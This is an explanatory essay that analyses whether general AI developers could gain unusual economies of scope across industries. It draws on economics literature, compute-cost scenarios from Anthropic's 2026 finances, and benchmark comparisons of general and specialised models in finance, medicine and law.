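# Will general AI developers gain unusual economies of scope across industries?

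## What economies of scope are and what would make them unusual

Companies such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google train general models, which are AI models trained on broad data and usable in many fields. *Market Concentration Implications of Foundation Models* (Vipra and Korinek, 2024) uses the other common name, foundation models, for large models that are "adaptable to downstream uses". The same model can draft a contract, summarise a loan file, propose a molecule for testing or write a program. It is expensive to train but costs almost nothing to copy.

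A company has economies of scope when it can do several kinds of work for less than specialised companies would spend doing the same work separately. Very few companies have become leading firms in a range of industries as wide as law, banking, drug discovery and software at the same time. Whether the maker of one general AI model could do so depends largely on whether using that model in all four businesses would produce such savings.

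### Measuring the saving

Panzar and Willig (1981), in *Economies of scope*, gave the idea its standard form. A firm has economies of scope when it can make several products for less than separate firms would spend on the same products in the same quantities. For two products the usual measure is

SC = [C(q1,0) + C(0,q2) − C(q1,q2)] / C(q1,q2)

where C(q1,0) is the cost to a firm that makes only the first product, C(0,q2) the cost to a firm that makes only the second, and C(q1,q2) the cost to one firm that makes both. Suppose a company that makes only legal software spends 60, a company that makes only hospital software spends 50, and one company that makes both spends 80. Then SC = (60 + 50 − 80) / 80 = 0.375, so separate production costs 37.5 percent more than joint production. At zero there is no saving. Below zero there are diseconomies of scope, and the two products are better off in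 separate firms.

The saving of 30 might come from an input that both products share. *Economies of Scope from Shared Inputs* (Koh and Raval, 2025) summarises the theory, in which economies of scope imply that a firm shares some input across its production lines, such as a machine, a management team, a brand or a piece of knowledge. Here, the shared input could be a model that costs 30 to train. Work specific to the legal product costs another 30, and work specific to the hospital product another 20. Two separate firms would each pay for training, while a joint firm would pay once.

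Much depends on the size of the other costs. Keep the model at 30, but let the two businesses need 300 and 200 of their own spending on staff, licences and sales. The joint firm still saves exactly 30, but SC drops to 30/530, or under 6 percent. Adding industries helps less than one might expect. If the shared cost is F and each of m industries has its own cost c, then

SC = (m − 1)F / (F + mc)

and this can never exceed F/c, however many industries the firm enters. With F at 30 and c at 25, ten industries give 0.96 and the ceiling is 1.2. With c at 250 the ceiling is 0.12. So an expensive model that copies for free doesn't guarantee large economies of scope. The model also has to be a large part of what each industry costs.

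Pulley and Humphrey (1991), in *Scope Economies*, applied the same measure to 205 large US banks in 1988. They estimated that producing five banking products (two kinds of deposit and three kinds of loan) separately would cost 50 percent more than producing them together. About half of the extra cost came from fixed costs, such as computers and branches, that a bank offering all five products pays once instead of five times. The rest came from what they call cost complementarity, where work on one product makes another cheaper. For example, a bank that already holds a customer's deposit records spends less on checking that customer's loan application.

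Pulley and Humphrey's estimate shouldn't be generalized much. When they grouped the same business into two products instead of five, it fell to 30 percent, because the comparison then had fewer hypothetical specialist firms, each paying the fixed cost again. Hardly any real bank makes only one of these products, so the stand-alone costs are extrapolations. Earlier studies of banks had produced results ranging from strong economies of scope to diseconomies. All five products are also banking products, often for the same customers, so combining a bank with a drug company would probably save much less.

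### Scale, scope and inputs that do not run out

Economies of scale, unlike economies of scope, arise when the unit cost of one product falls as the firm makes more of it. A developer that sells its legal tool to a thousand law firms instead of ten gains economies of scale because it spreads the training cost over more customers. If it then uses the same model in hospitals, the further saving is an economy of scope. People probably confuse the two because the same training cost can produce both, but they can differ greatly in size. Pulley and Humphrey found large economies of scope but only slight economies of scale in the same banks.

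The distinction matters because much of the AI literature is about scale rather than scope. *AGI will drastically increase economies of scale* is mostly about how large a company could grow if AI workers removed the cost of coordinating people. Brookings' *The last mile problem in AI* argues that AI systems cost so much to develop that a firm may need very wide deployment just to break even, which applies to both scale and scope. Korinek and Vipra (2024), in *Concentrating Intelligence*, find significant economies of scale and scope in foundation models and think these may push the market for those models towards concentration. But a developer could dominate that market without being good at running a business in another industry, such as a bank.

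A shared input is valuable to a firm with many businesses when one business can use it without leaving less for the others. Economists call such an input non-rival. A chemical formula is non-rival, but a warehouse is rival because space filled with one product can't hold another. Ding (2023), in *Industry Linkages from Joint Production*, illustrates the difference with General Electric, which made both jet engines and MRI scanners. If demand for engines rises and the company hires more scientists, some of their ideas may improve the scanners too. If the shared input is rival, like real estate, growth in one business leaves less of it for the others.

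Ding then tested this on US manufacturers between 1997 and 2007 by measuring how changes in foreign demand in one of a firm's industries affected its sales in the others. Averaged over all pairs of industries, the effect was small. But where two industries drew heavily on the same knowledge inputs (research, software, management, professional services), higher demand in one raised sales in the other, and where they shared little knowledge, it tended to lower them. Sharing other kinds of input made no clear difference. In Ding's illustration, demand rises by about 10 percent in all the industries of two firms. Sales in a given industry then grow by about 6 percent in the firm whose industries share more knowledge and by about 1 percent in the firm whose industries share less.

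So non-rival inputs have the effect the theory predicts, at least in manufacturing, but the effect is modest on average. Ding estimates that a 10 percent increase in one industry's output lowers prices in other industries by an average of 0.4 percent. The same increase in computer electronics lowers prices elsewhere by 1.4 percent, while in flavouring syrup, at the other extreme, it raises them by 0.1 percent.

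A general model looks like a purer case than any of these. Ding found that knowledge inputs are only partly non-rival, plausibly because two divisions can use the same idea but can't both have the scientist's time at once. *Transformative AI and Firms*, by Chatterji, Rock and Talamàs, describes a future in which AI turns scarce, expensive talent into an input with a high fixed cost and a marginal cost near zero. (Chatterji was OpenAI's chief economist when the paper came out, though OpenAI did not support the work.) The skill is stored in the model's weights, the numbers that training produces, which can be copied from one machine to another. But running the model takes computing power, which is as rival as warehouse space, since a chip working on a legal brief can't search for a drug at the same time.

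### Renting, selling products, running the business

"Operating in many industries" can mean quite different things for an AI developer, and the case for economies of scope changes with each.

- The developer can rent the model to every industry. It does this through an API, a metered interface that lets a customer's software send requests to the model and pay by use. Other companies then do the adaptation, meaning the further training, tools, data connections and testing that make a general model useful in one line of work. A firm that builds an industry product on a rented model is an application company. Chatterji and colleagues expect many of these, in finance, health and energy among other fields.
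- It can sell industry-specific products. Here the developer does the adaptation itself and sells, say, a contract-review tool to law firms. It now competes with application companies that rent its model, but the law firms still practise the law.
- It can run the industry's businesses, which means giving the legal advice, making the loans or bringing the drug to market, and taking the profit or loss. *How the AI labs make profit maybe eventually* raises this as a last resort for companies that can't earn enough from renting: they keep their models in-house and build companies within the company. Quantitative trading and pharmaceuticals are two of the industries it mentions.

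Further down this list, the developer is more involved in each industry, and the model makes up a smaller share of the developer's costs. The developer could therefore gain unusual economies of scope from renting out the model but not from running a business itself.

In the earlier example, suppose the developer trains its model for 30 and rents it to two independent companies, which spend 30 and 20 of their own on the legal and hospital products. Total spending is 80, the same as for the single joint firm, so the whole saving from sharing the model is achieved without one firm running both businesses. Now suppose the developer enters both industries itself and, as a newcomer, spends 40 and 30 where the specialists spent 30 and 20. Its total is 100. By the formula it still has economies of scope of 0.10, because two stand-alone firms that each trained their own model would spend 110 between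 them. But total spending is 20 higher than if the developer only rented out its model.

The main problem with applying the textbook measure to AI is that it assumes a separate firm must bear the whole fixed cost, but an API lets that firm rent the model instead. A developer gains by going beyond selling API access only if something else is cheaper to do inside one company, or if something is lost when the model is rented. This is a version of Ronald Coase's question of why firms do some things themselves and buy others on the market. Low copying costs alone don't justify going deeper into an industry, though some developers may well have other good reasons to do so.

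Renting out a technology may also lead a firm to make it more general. Conti, Gambardella and Novelli (2019), in *Specializing in Generality*, argue that a firm planning to supply many industries has more reason to make its resource general, and that a firm with a general resource has more reason to supply other firms instead of entering their markets directly. If that holds for AI, the breadth of a general model is some reason to expect its developer to remain a supplier.

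### What would count as unusual

An AI developer's economies of scope would be unusual if they let it profitably serve a wider range of industries than earlier diversified firms and earlier makers of general inputs did. Some economies of scope would be unsurprising, since large companies have always had them.

Diversified firms, those in more than one industry, are common, but most are in only a few. In Ding's data, about a fifth of US manufacturers are diversified, and they account for three-quarters of manufacturing sales. The median firm among them is in two industries out of 206. Koh and Raval studied some 450 of the largest manufacturers, using surveys that the US Federal Trade Commission ran from 1974 to 1977. These firms averaged about ten lines of business. Only 8 percent had a single manufacturing line, and 5 percent had more than twenty.

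The surveys followed a wave of conglomerate mergers, so American firms were probably more diversified than usual at the time. The surveys also define lines of business narrowly, counting flat glass and glass containers as two. By a count like this, a developer with profitable businesses in law, banking, drug discovery and software would have only four lines, but they would differ from each other much more than most of these manufacturers' lines did. A measure of scope therefore has to include how different the industries are as well as how many there are.

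Sharing inputs brought modest gains, even to firms with many lines. Koh and Raval estimate that halving a firm's shared inputs would cut its revenue by 3.4 percent on average, and by 4.0 percent for firms with ten or more lines. A later presentation of *Economies of Scope from Shared Inputs* (Koh and Raval 2026) puts the loss from a 90 percent cut at 7.4 percent. Koh and Raval also simulated some 33,000 mergers between firms with no lines in common, and access to each other's shared inputs raised revenue by an average of 1.5 to 2.4 percent. These estimates are a good baseline for ordinary firms but a poor forecast for AI developers, because the shared inputs were capital, management and marketing, none of which can be copied the way a model can.

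Makers of general inputs had the opposite profile. In *General Purpose Technologies*, Bresnahan and Trajtenberg (1992) gave that name to the few key technologies, such as the steam engine, that seem to drive whole eras of growth. These technologies spread through much of the economy, but their makers didn't necessarily get rich in proportion. IPWatchdog (2018), a trade publication, cites a study in which the adoption of container shipping between 1967 and 1982 raised the value of trade by 1,240 percent, and reports that only a small fraction of that value became profit for the pioneers. It adds that other studies found much the same for the steam engine and electricity. This evidence is second-hand, but it fits what business scholars expect. Gambardella, Heaton and colleagues, in *Profiting from Enabling Technologies?*, argue that profiting from a technology with uses in many fields is fundamentally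 different from profiting from a less widely useful one. According to *Profiting from Innovation in the Digital Economy*, part of the difficulty is that no innovator can in practice own all the complementary assets, such as licences, data and distribution, that so many industries need besides the technology.

What counts as unusual depends on how a developer reaches other industries. If it rents a model to every industry, it would only match the reach of the makers of engines and electrical equipment. To surpass them, it would have to keep an unusually large share of the value. A developer that sells industry products or runs businesses should be compared with the diversified firms, and would have to make money in more industries, or less closely related ones, than they did.

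The record of diversified firms suggests that a developer is unlikely to get that far, but the ability to copy workers could change this. Hanson (2019), in *How lumpy AI services?*, recalls that people like Marx and Engels expected a monopolist to take over each industry and the monopolists to merge into a few firms that ran everything. But most manufacturers in Ding's data never got past one industry, and investors have often valued diversified firms at less than the combined value of comparable single-industry firms, a gap known as the diversification discount. *What fully automated firms will look like*, an essay on which Ege Erdil and Tamay Besiroglu collaborated, suggests that a company able to copy its best workers, managers and whole teams might have little reason to pay another firm's markup and could spread across the economy. The essay's stated confidence is only 25 percent. It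 also stops short of a single firm that owns everything, because a company that large would still need profits and losses in an outside market to detect when its plans were wrong.

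## How a copyable model lowers the cost of entering another industry

A company entering an industry with AI has to pay for training a model (F), adapting it to the work (a), and everything else the industry requires, called complementary assets (k). A developer that already has a general model has paid F, so entering the next industry costs it only a + k.

In a hypothetical example, F = $10 billion, a = $0.1 billion and k = $1 billion in every industry. Ten separate firms that each train their own model pay 10 × (10 + 0.1 + 1) = $111 billion. One firm that trains a single model and enters all ten industries pays 10 + 10 × (0.1 + 1) = $21 billion. SC is therefore (111 − 21)/21, or about 4.3, compared with Pulley and Humphrey's estimate of 0.5 for banks.

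The calculation uses the earlier formula for m industries, with c now split into a and k. In the ten-industry example, changes in a and k have these effects (F stays at $10 billion, and all costs are in billions of dollars):

| Adaptation, a | Complementary assets, k | Ten firms pay | One firm pays | SC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 1 | 111 | 21 | 4.3 |
| 0 | 1 | 110 | 20 | 4.5 |
| 5 | 1 | 160 | 70 | 1.3 |
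| 0.1 | 10 | 201 | 111 | 0.81 |
| 0.1 | 50 | 601 | 511 | 0.18 |

The joint firm saves $90 billion in every row because it avoids nine training runs, but the saving matters less as the other costs grow. Making adaptation free would raise SC only from 4.3 to 4.5, since k is already ten times as large as a. An industry where k is $50 billion remains expensive to enter however good the model is.

If a business with these same costs earns a profit of 10 percent of its revenue for ten years, then, ignoring interest, a developer recovers its $1.1 billion with revenue of $1.1 billion a year. A newcomer that has to train its own model needs $11.1 billion a year. A general model should therefore open up many industries that are too small to justify a model of their own. But if k is $50 billion, the developer needs $50.1 billion a year, which is only about a sixth less than the newcomer's $60.1 billion.

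Training costs also recur, because developers keep replacing their models. If every firm needs a new $10 billion model each year for five years and must adapt each one, but pays k only once, SC in the basic example rises from 4.3 to 6.9. But all these figures hold only if rivals train their own models, because a rival that rents one avoids most of F.

### The argument from copying

Copying seems to lower the cost of entry most when the shared model accounts for nearly all the cost of automating a task. Suppose it costs $1 trillion to automate each task from scratch. Companies would automate the most profitable tasks first and might take decades to reach the rest. Now suppose instead that a general intelligence costs $999 billion and adapting it to each task costs $1 billion. The first task still costs $1 trillion, but the second costs a thousandth of that. Ten tasks cost $1,009 billion instead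 of $10 trillion, so SC is about 8.9, and for a hundred tasks it is about 90. The owner of such a model could quite quickly go from automating almost nothing to automating almost anything.

This illustration leaves out k, the cost of complementary assets for each task. If k is $100 billion, SC for ten tasks falls from 8.9 to about 4.5. That is still very large, but it depends on a training cost far higher than any developer has paid so far.

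Copying might also reduce k, since much of what an entrant lacks is experienced people. In *What fully automated firms will look like*, Dwarkesh Patel argues that firms today struggle to hire and train good staff, whereas copies of a company's best AI workers would keep all their tacit knowledge. Thousands of copies would share the cost of training, so the company could afford to give them much deeper expertise than it could give one person. It could also copy a team that had worked well together to take on a thousand projects at once. Patel quotes the writer Gwern Branwen, who asks why exceptional corporations don't clone themselves and take over every market, and answers that they consist of people, who can't be copied.

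Suppose that in the cost model, $0.6 billion of the $1 billion cost of entering each industry (k) goes to recruiting and training specialists, and that copying the model eliminates this cost. One firm's total cost for ten industries then falls from $21 billion to $15 billion, and SC rises from 4.3 to 6.

Patel also expects copies to pool what they learn. A human employee needs years to absorb what colleagues already know, but AI copies could pass their experience back to a central model through written summaries, the model's internal representations or changes to its weights. He compares this to Tesla's driving software, which can learn from the records of millions of drivers. A copy that handles insurance claims might learn something useful for loan applications, in which case the adaptation cost a would fall with each industry the firm enters. If adaptation cost $1 billion in the first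 industry and 20 percent less in each one after that, adapting to ten industries would cost about $4.5 billion instead of $10 billion.

Pooled experience is probably a better reason for one firm to operate in many industries than the saving on F. A specialist can share in F by renting the model, but it gets the pooled experience only if the developer builds that experience into the version it rents out. But the firm must be able to learn from its work in each industry, and clients in law or medicine may not let it reuse their records.

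These arguments are mostly about the future. The 25 percent confidence stated in *What fully automated firms will look like* applies to a world with AIs that can do basically anything a human can. Patel also says that General Motors could hire Tesla's engineers, or create AI equivalents, and still lack Tesla's driving model and the millions of hours of driving behind it. If every firm can copy good workers, he expects incumbents' protection to come from industry-specific knowledge and data. Copying could therefore shrink one part of k while making another part more valuable.

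Some evidence suggests that large numbers of copies are already cheap to run. According to *Anthropic*, a profile by the private-company research firm Sacra, Anthropic reported in September 2026 that about 950 agents running its Claude model had searched biological datasets for 21 hours. They used 210 million tokens, the word fragments developers use to measure usage, and helped identify an enzyme system whose function is still under investigation. Even at $50 per million tokens, the highest Claude price Sacra lists, the search would have cost $10,500, or about 53 cents per agent per hour if all the agents ran throughout. Few companies could hire a researcher at that rate, although this was one task that suited the technology, and other work may need far more tokens per hour.

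### Resources that one business takes from another

Each copy of an AI worker still needs a chip to run on. *What fully automated firms will look like* argues that once talent is free to copy, computing power limits the number of workers. The developer also needs engineers to adapt the model and senior managers to decide what to do with it, and as with chips, time they spend on one industry can't be spent on another.

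Levinthal and Wu (2010), in *Opportunity Costs and Non-Scale Free Capabilities*, call a capability scale-free if it is non-rival, so that a diversifying firm can use it in a new business without taking it away from existing ones. A computer program is scale-free, and a brand name mostly is. A product development team isn't, because the firm has to divide its time. Whether a capability is scale-free is separate from how widely it applies. An auditor can work for almost any kind of company, but an hour spent on one company's books isn't available to the others. Levinthal and Wu also give the example of power-generating equipment, which is much like AI chips in that both are useful nearly everywhere, but capacity used for one task can't be used for another at the same time.

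In their formal model, the cost of making one unit in a given business is

c = r / (S × t × T)

where r is the price of capital, S is the strength of the firm's scale-free capabilities in that business, T is its total stock of the capabilities it has to divide, and t is the share of T that the business gets. S can be just as high in a second business as in the first. But the shares have to add up to 1, so if the firm moves half of T to a new business, unit costs in the old one double.

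Suppose a firm sells 100 units at a price of 40, and its unit cost is 10 when one business gets all of T. It makes a profit of 3,000 on revenue of 4,000, a margin of 75 percent. If it enters a second business with the same price and volume and splits T evenly, unit costs rise to 20 in both. Total profit rises to 4,000, but revenue doubles to 8,000, so the margin falls to 50 percent. Entry was still the right decision because it raised total profit. Levinthal and Wu prove a general version of this result for a simple model of price competition, and it holds even when the firm's capabilities work equally well in both businesses.

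If the price in the second business had been below 30, the firm should have stayed out. At a price of 29 and a unit cost of 10, the second business would have had a margin of 66 percent on its own, but it still wouldn't have been worth the capabilities it would take from the first.

Firms should therefore diversify mainly when their existing markets stop offering good uses for these capabilities. Levinthal and Wu's example is Intel, which moved towards mobile phones and consumer electronics as growth in PC processors slowed. They also cite research by Roberts and McEvily in which drug companies that entered a new product market did worse in their existing ones. The leading AI developers are not yet in Intel's position. Nolan (2026) reports in *Anthropic’s growth slowed and costs jumped in the third quarter* that Anthropic's revenue was $17 billion in the third quarter of 2026, up from $1.4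 billion a year earlier. Quarterly growth slowed from about 144 percent in the second quarter to 47 percent in the third, but a market growing that fast still offers plenty of uses for scarce engineers and chips.

*Hyperspecialization and Hyperscaling* (Giustiziero, Kretschmer and colleagues, 2021) uses similar reasoning to explain why many digital firms are enormous but narrow. In its model, output in an activity is proportional to the resources a firm puts into it, raised to the power σ. With σ at 0.5, half the resources produce 71 percent of the output, so a firm produces more in total by splitting them between two activities. With σ at 1.5, half the resources produce only 35 percent, so splitting them yields a total of 71 percent of what the firm would make by concentrating on one activity. Giustiziero and colleagues expect digital firms to have σ above 1, because software is cheap to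 copy and distribute, more users bring more data, and many digital products become more useful as more people join.

A firm like this should give up a lot of profit to partners before doing their work itself. If its resources are equally productive in both activities and σ is 1.5, the model implies it should leave the second activity to a partner unless the partner takes more than about 65 percent of the value. One of the paper's examples is Scale AI, which labels data for companies that train AI. It could in theory have built AI products for end users, but that would have taken resources away from a labelling business it could expand cheaply.

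Applying this theory to AI developers requires some care. It concerns vertical scope, meaning whether a firm also carries out another stage in making the same product. That fits a developer deciding whether to build a legal product on its own model better than one deciding whether to enter banking as well as law. The paper supports the theory with a mathematical model and examples of digital firms, not a statistical test. The theory also implies that a firm should take on more activities when its resources are more useful in them, and a general model may be the most widely useful resource any firm has had. So the theory predicts specialisation from one property of a general model and expansion from another, and doesn't establish which effect is stronger.

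AI may relieve some of the shortage of engineers. Sacra cites a report in *The Information* that Anthropic's 15-person chip team uses Claude for engineering and design work, although the report gave no figure for the time saved. But copies of the model need computing power to do engineers' work, so the shortage of engineers would partly become a shortage of computing power.

### Entering a low-margin industry when computing power is scarce

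A hypothetical developer could enter insurance claims processing and earn revenue of $1 billion a year. The business would use $300 million of computing power and $650 million of other inputs, leaving a profit of $50 million, or 5 percent of revenue. To isolate the effect of computing power, this example assumes that copying, adaptation and complementary assets are free. The developer's existing customers pay it $2 for every $1 of computing power they use. After subtracting that $1 and $0.20 of other costs, the developer makes $0.80 in profit.

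Whether entry pays depends on where the $300 million of computing power comes from:

- If the developer can buy more at the usual price, entry adds $50 million a year to its profit.
- If it can buy more only at short notice and at a 50 percent premium, the computing power costs $450 million and the new business loses $100 million. Any premium above about 17 percent wipes out the profit.
- If it can't buy more at all, it has to take the computing power from existing customers, on whom it was making $240 million. After the $50 million from claims processing, it is $190 million worse off.
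- If it has already paid for computing power that now sits idle, the $300 million is not an extra cost, and entry adds $350 million.

The model, the industry and the product are the same in all four cases. Knowing that a developer can copy its model for free is therefore little help in judging whether it should enter an industry, unless we also know how busy the developer's chips are.

When computing power is scarce, the profit on each dollar of it matters more than the margin on sales. A wholesale business with the same $50 million profit might need only $30 million of computing power. Taking that computing power from existing customers would cost $24 million in lost profit, so entry would still add $26 million a year. Scarcity mainly keeps developers out of businesses that use a lot of computing power and earn little from it.

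### Are developers short of computing power?

In 2026 at least one general AI developer, Anthropic, paid extra for computing power at short notice. Josh You's *Anthropic’s compute spending is increasing by 4x per year* puts the company's spending on computing and infrastructure at nearly $10 billion in the third quarter, against $433 million in the whole of 2023. About $5 billion of computing power in that quarter came from short-term deals, according to Sacra. Nolan reports that Anthropic's filing for a share offering said short-term computing power "currently costs significantly more" than computing power under its multi-year deals. The company went from an operating profit of $974 million to an operating loss of $567 million, and named short-term computing power as the main reason. It also recorded $2 billion in non-cash charges for matching employees' donations.

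Anthropic had also rationed use earlier in the year. It capped usage at peak hours and, according to an unnamed source in Axios' *AI's compute wars* (2026), scheduled training around those hours to reduce costs. OpenAI responded to the cap by announcing that it would double its own limits, so not every developer was equally short of computing capacity. But the shortage seems fairly general. Sevilla (2026), in *Is a compute crunch coming?*, estimates that demand for tokens is growing much faster than supply, even though supply is also growing rapidly. Li, in *AI inference capacity grew 4.6× in one year*, finds that the world's capacity to run AI agents grew nearly twice as much as raw computing capacity, which grew 2.6 times.

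Developers seem to be held back less by money than by how soon they can get computing power. Epoch AI's *Will financing bottleneck AI compute* suggests that institutional investors will lend against Anthropic's promises of long-term payments, at least when suppliers such as Google and Broadcom take on part of the risk. But a developer can't easily buy a finished data centre at short notice, and its suppliers may want the chips themselves. Forlini (2026), in *Anthropic plans to spend up to $567 billion on compute*, notes Anthropic's warning that Amazon, Google and Microsoft, which sell it computing power and also compete with it, could "prioritize their own compute needs". Google is less exposed to this because it has its own chips and data centres, but it can't use a chip for search or rent it to Anthropic while using it to run a bank.

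Some evidence suggests that the shortage of computing power is not extreme. Price reductions and contractual discounts lowered Anthropic's revenue by about $600 million between the second and third quarters. A company that could sell all its capacity at the old prices would have less reason to lower them. But competition, or models that are cheaper to run, could explain the cuts even during a shortage. Overall, Anthropic's third quarter looks most like the case in which a developer can get more computing power, but only at a premium. That premium would be enough to deter it from entering many low-margin businesses.

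### Running costs against training costs

Economies of scope also depend on how training costs compare with running costs, because industries share the cost of training but each adds its own running costs. In the ten-industry example, SC was 4.3 when running the model cost nothing. If each industry uses $3 billion of computing power over the life of the model, SC falls to about 1.8, and at $10 billion it falls to 0.74. Developers whose models run constantly for paying customers may therefore have smaller economies of scope than their large training costs suggest.

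Published accounts don't cleanly separate the cost of research from the cost of serving customers. Sacra calculates that Anthropic's revenue was 1.72 times its spending on computing and infrastructure in the third quarter of 2026, down from 2.08 times in the second, but that spending covers both. OpenAI's 2025 accounts, which a journalist made public and *Anthropic, Adding It Up* discusses, show revenue of $13.07 billion and costs of $34 billion. OpenAI paid close to half of the $34 billion to Microsoft, its largest supplier of computing power. Microsoft received about 81 percent of what OpenAI recorded as cost of revenue, which is roughly the direct cost of serving customers. So OpenAI probably spent a large amount on serving customers, most of it on computing.

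Dean and Larsen (2026), in *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation*, give a hypothetical example of a developer that devotes 66 percent of its computing power to making models more capable. If that share is about right, most computing power goes into improvements that every industry can share, which favours large economies of scope. But a new business also has to compete with research for chips. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, interprets the company's core plan as using AI to automate the development of better AI, and notes its claim that it will lose to rivals if it fails. A company that believes this will be reluctant to move chips from research to processing insurance claims, even when doing so is profitable.

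Falling prices should make computing power less of an obstacle to entering some industries over time. Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, summarises research finding that the price of a given level of AI performance is dropping faster than the price of any earlier transformative technology. Claims processing probably doesn't get much harder from year to year. If the cost of its computing power falls from $300 million to $30 million a year, it no longer takes much computing power away from other uses. In industries that always benefit from a more capable model, such as drug discovery, running bigger models for longer may use up the savings.

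The opportunity cost could also fall suddenly. Anthropic has committed to about $895 billion of future spending, nearly all of it on computing and infrastructure, and Sacra reports that $69.8 billion of this is due in the year starting October 2026. Its customers have made no commitments on that scale. Kahn (2026) warns in *Anthropic's S-1 makes clear it's on the hook for billions in compute* that these obligations would squeeze its margins if demand slowed. A slowdown would also leave it with chips it had paid for but couldn't fully use, and entering another industry costs least when chips are idle. The business historian Alfred Chandler, whom Levinthal and Wu cite, describes a precedent in which DuPont and General Electric came under great pressure to diversify from the late 1920s, after they had built up skilled staff and equipment for markets that then stopped growing.

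## Whether one general model beats specialised models

A developer can spread its training cost across industries only if the same model is good enough in all of them. In the ten-industry example, sharing a $10 billion model gave an SC of 4.3. If each industry needed its own model, trained from scratch at the same cost, one firm serving all ten would spend as much as ten separate firms, and SC would be zero. If the developer had to repeat half the training for each industry, SC would be about 0.7.

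### Many tools or one broad model

Robin Hanson expects most of the value to lie in specific tools. In AI Impacts' *Conversation with Robin Hanson* (2019), he argues that intelligence consists of having many tools, none of them fully general. Organisms and industrial economies improve through many small changes, and he sees no reason for AI to be different. He recalls that in the 1960s people thought a machine that could play chess could do anything, because they didn't appreciate how varied other tasks are. Eric Drexler's report *Reframing Superintelligence* (2019) similarly describes "general intelligence" as a whole economy of AI services. Some readers took this to mean that companies would train a separate model for each task, although Drexler may not have intended that.

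The opposing view is that specialised models' gains don't last. A specialised model may beat the best general ones at diagnosis or legal reasoning, but the next general model catches up and improves at everything else too. This view applies AI researcher Rich Sutton's "bitter lesson", that methods which rely on more computing power eventually beat methods that rely on human expertise. Like Patel, some who hold this view also expect AI copies to pool what they learn.

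Critics reply that even a very capable model needs the context of a particular job, such as a company's internal documents and what its clients want. Supplying that context is a kind of specialisation. A model can read only a limited amount at once, and training it on new material can make it forget old skills. Merging separately learned skills may also take a lot of work, as fitting someone else's code into a program does.

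Defenders of the general model answer that people become competent at most jobs within six months to three years. Part of what they learn is common to the profession, and a general model would already have that knowledge, so the part specific to one employer is probably small. This seems right for many jobs, but even a small amount of context could be expensive to supply if it is confidential, unwritten or different for every customer.

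### Early tests in finance and medicine

In 2023 researchers could compare GPT-4, then OpenAI's best general model, with a large model made for one industry. BloombergGPT had 50 billion parameters, and its training mixed financial and general text. Li, Chan and colleagues (2023), in *Are ChatGPT and GPT-4 General-Purpose Solvers for Financial Text Analytics?*, tested GPT-4 on eight financial datasets and compared its results with published ones for BloombergGPT and for much smaller models trained on a single task. The best scores, out of 100, were:

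| Task | GPT-4 | BloombergGPT | Small single-task model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Judging the tone of financial news | 86 | 51 | 84 |
| Judging the tone of news and posts on a given topic | 88 | 75 | 87 |
| Judging the mood of tweets about a stock | 72 | – | 72 |
| Classifying commodity headlines | 86 | 82 | 95 |
| Finding names in financial agreements | 57 | 61 | 83 |
| Finding relationships in company filings | 47 | – | 56 |
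| Answering numerical questions | 78 | – | 69 |
| Answering them over a conversation | 76 | 43 | 61 |

GPT-4 beat BloombergGPT on four of the five datasets with scores for both. This is weak evidence against specialisation itself, because GPT-4's advantage may have come from its size, as Li and colleagues suggest. The small models clearly beat GPT-4 on three tasks, but their scores depended heavily on their training data. The best model for finding names scored 83 after training on similar financial agreements, while the same kind of model scored only 17 after training on general text. On the numerical questions, neither approach matched human experts, who scored about 90.

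In a similar comparison in medicine, the general model did better. *Can Generalist Foundation Models Outcompete Special-Purpose Tuning?* (2023) compared GPT-4 with specialist models, including Google's Med-PaLM 2, on nine sets of medical questions. It used Medprompt, which changes the instructions given to a model but not its weights. Medprompt finds worked examples similar to the question, prompts the model to reason in steps, and combines several answers given with the options in different orders (*From Medprompt to o1*, 2024).

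GPT-4 with the Medprompt prompting method scored highest on all nine sets of medical questions. On questions in the style of the US medical licensing exam, it made 27 percent fewer errors than the best specialist model and needed far fewer model calls. Medprompt used no medical expertise, so developers could apply it to other fields at little extra cost. But a hospital also needs a model that works with its records and procedures, which these exam questions didn't test.

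Something similar happened later in law. Harvey, which sells software to law firms, had its own legal model. According to Sacra, it dropped that model after general models began to beat it on Harvey's own test, BigLaw Bench. By 2026 Harvey was training models again, this time starting from general models that others had built.

### How general models do across occupations

In newer tests, models produce the documents, spreadsheets and designs that professionals are paid for. *GDPval* (Patwardhan, Dias and colleagues, 2025), a study from OpenAI, covers 1,320 tasks from 44 occupations in nine sectors, written by professionals with an average of 14 years' experience. For 220 of the tasks, other experts compared the models' work with a professional's without being told which was which. The best model, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.1, matched or beat the professional 47.6 percent of the time.

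That average covers large differences between fields. The strongest models came close to parity in government, retail and wholesale trade, but every model did badly in some sectors. Gizmodo lists clerks, sales managers and software developers among the occupations where models did best. Success rates also fell steadily as tasks got longer.

GDPval probably understates the need for adaptation because its tasks come with full instructions and exclude work that depends on tacit knowledge, private personal data or a company's own software. When Patwardhan and colleagues cut the instructions to 42 percent of their original length, GPT-5 did worse, mainly because it had trouble working out the context.

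*Agents' Last Exam* (Sun, Han and colleagues, 2026) covered more fields, with 1,490 tasks from 55 industries. Most were projects that experts had already completed for their work. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 did best but fully completed only 24 percent of a public sample. Average scores, which give partial credit, ranged from under 25 percent in education to between 55 and 85 percent in computational mathematics and in agriculture and environment. Business and law averaged about 50 to 55 percent. GPT-5.5 and Anthropic's Fable 5 had similar strengths and weaknesses, which Sun and colleagues attribute partly to training that includes far more programming than other professional work.

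They also examined Claude Opus 4.7's failures. About three-quarters came from misunderstanding the task or choosing the wrong approach, and they conclude that the main obstacle was a lack of domain knowledge. This somewhat supports Hanson, since the models lacked many specific things that experts know. But a developer could add much of that knowledge to its next general model.

Developers already seem to be doing this. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra*, the announcement of a model released in September 2026, mentions "targeted training for professional environments". Such training moves some of the cost of adapting the model into the shared cost of training it, but the gains vary by field. Compared with OpenAI's previous model, GPT-6 Astra's score rose from 18.1 to 41.4 percent on AutomationBench, a test of business workflows, but only from 60.5 to 63.4 percent on HealthBench Professional, a medical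 test. Points on different tests aren't strictly comparable, but the contrast is large. Artificial Analysis (2026), which tests models independently, found that GPT-6 Astra did worse than its predecessor on Artificial Analysis's version of GDPval, but better on longer projects.

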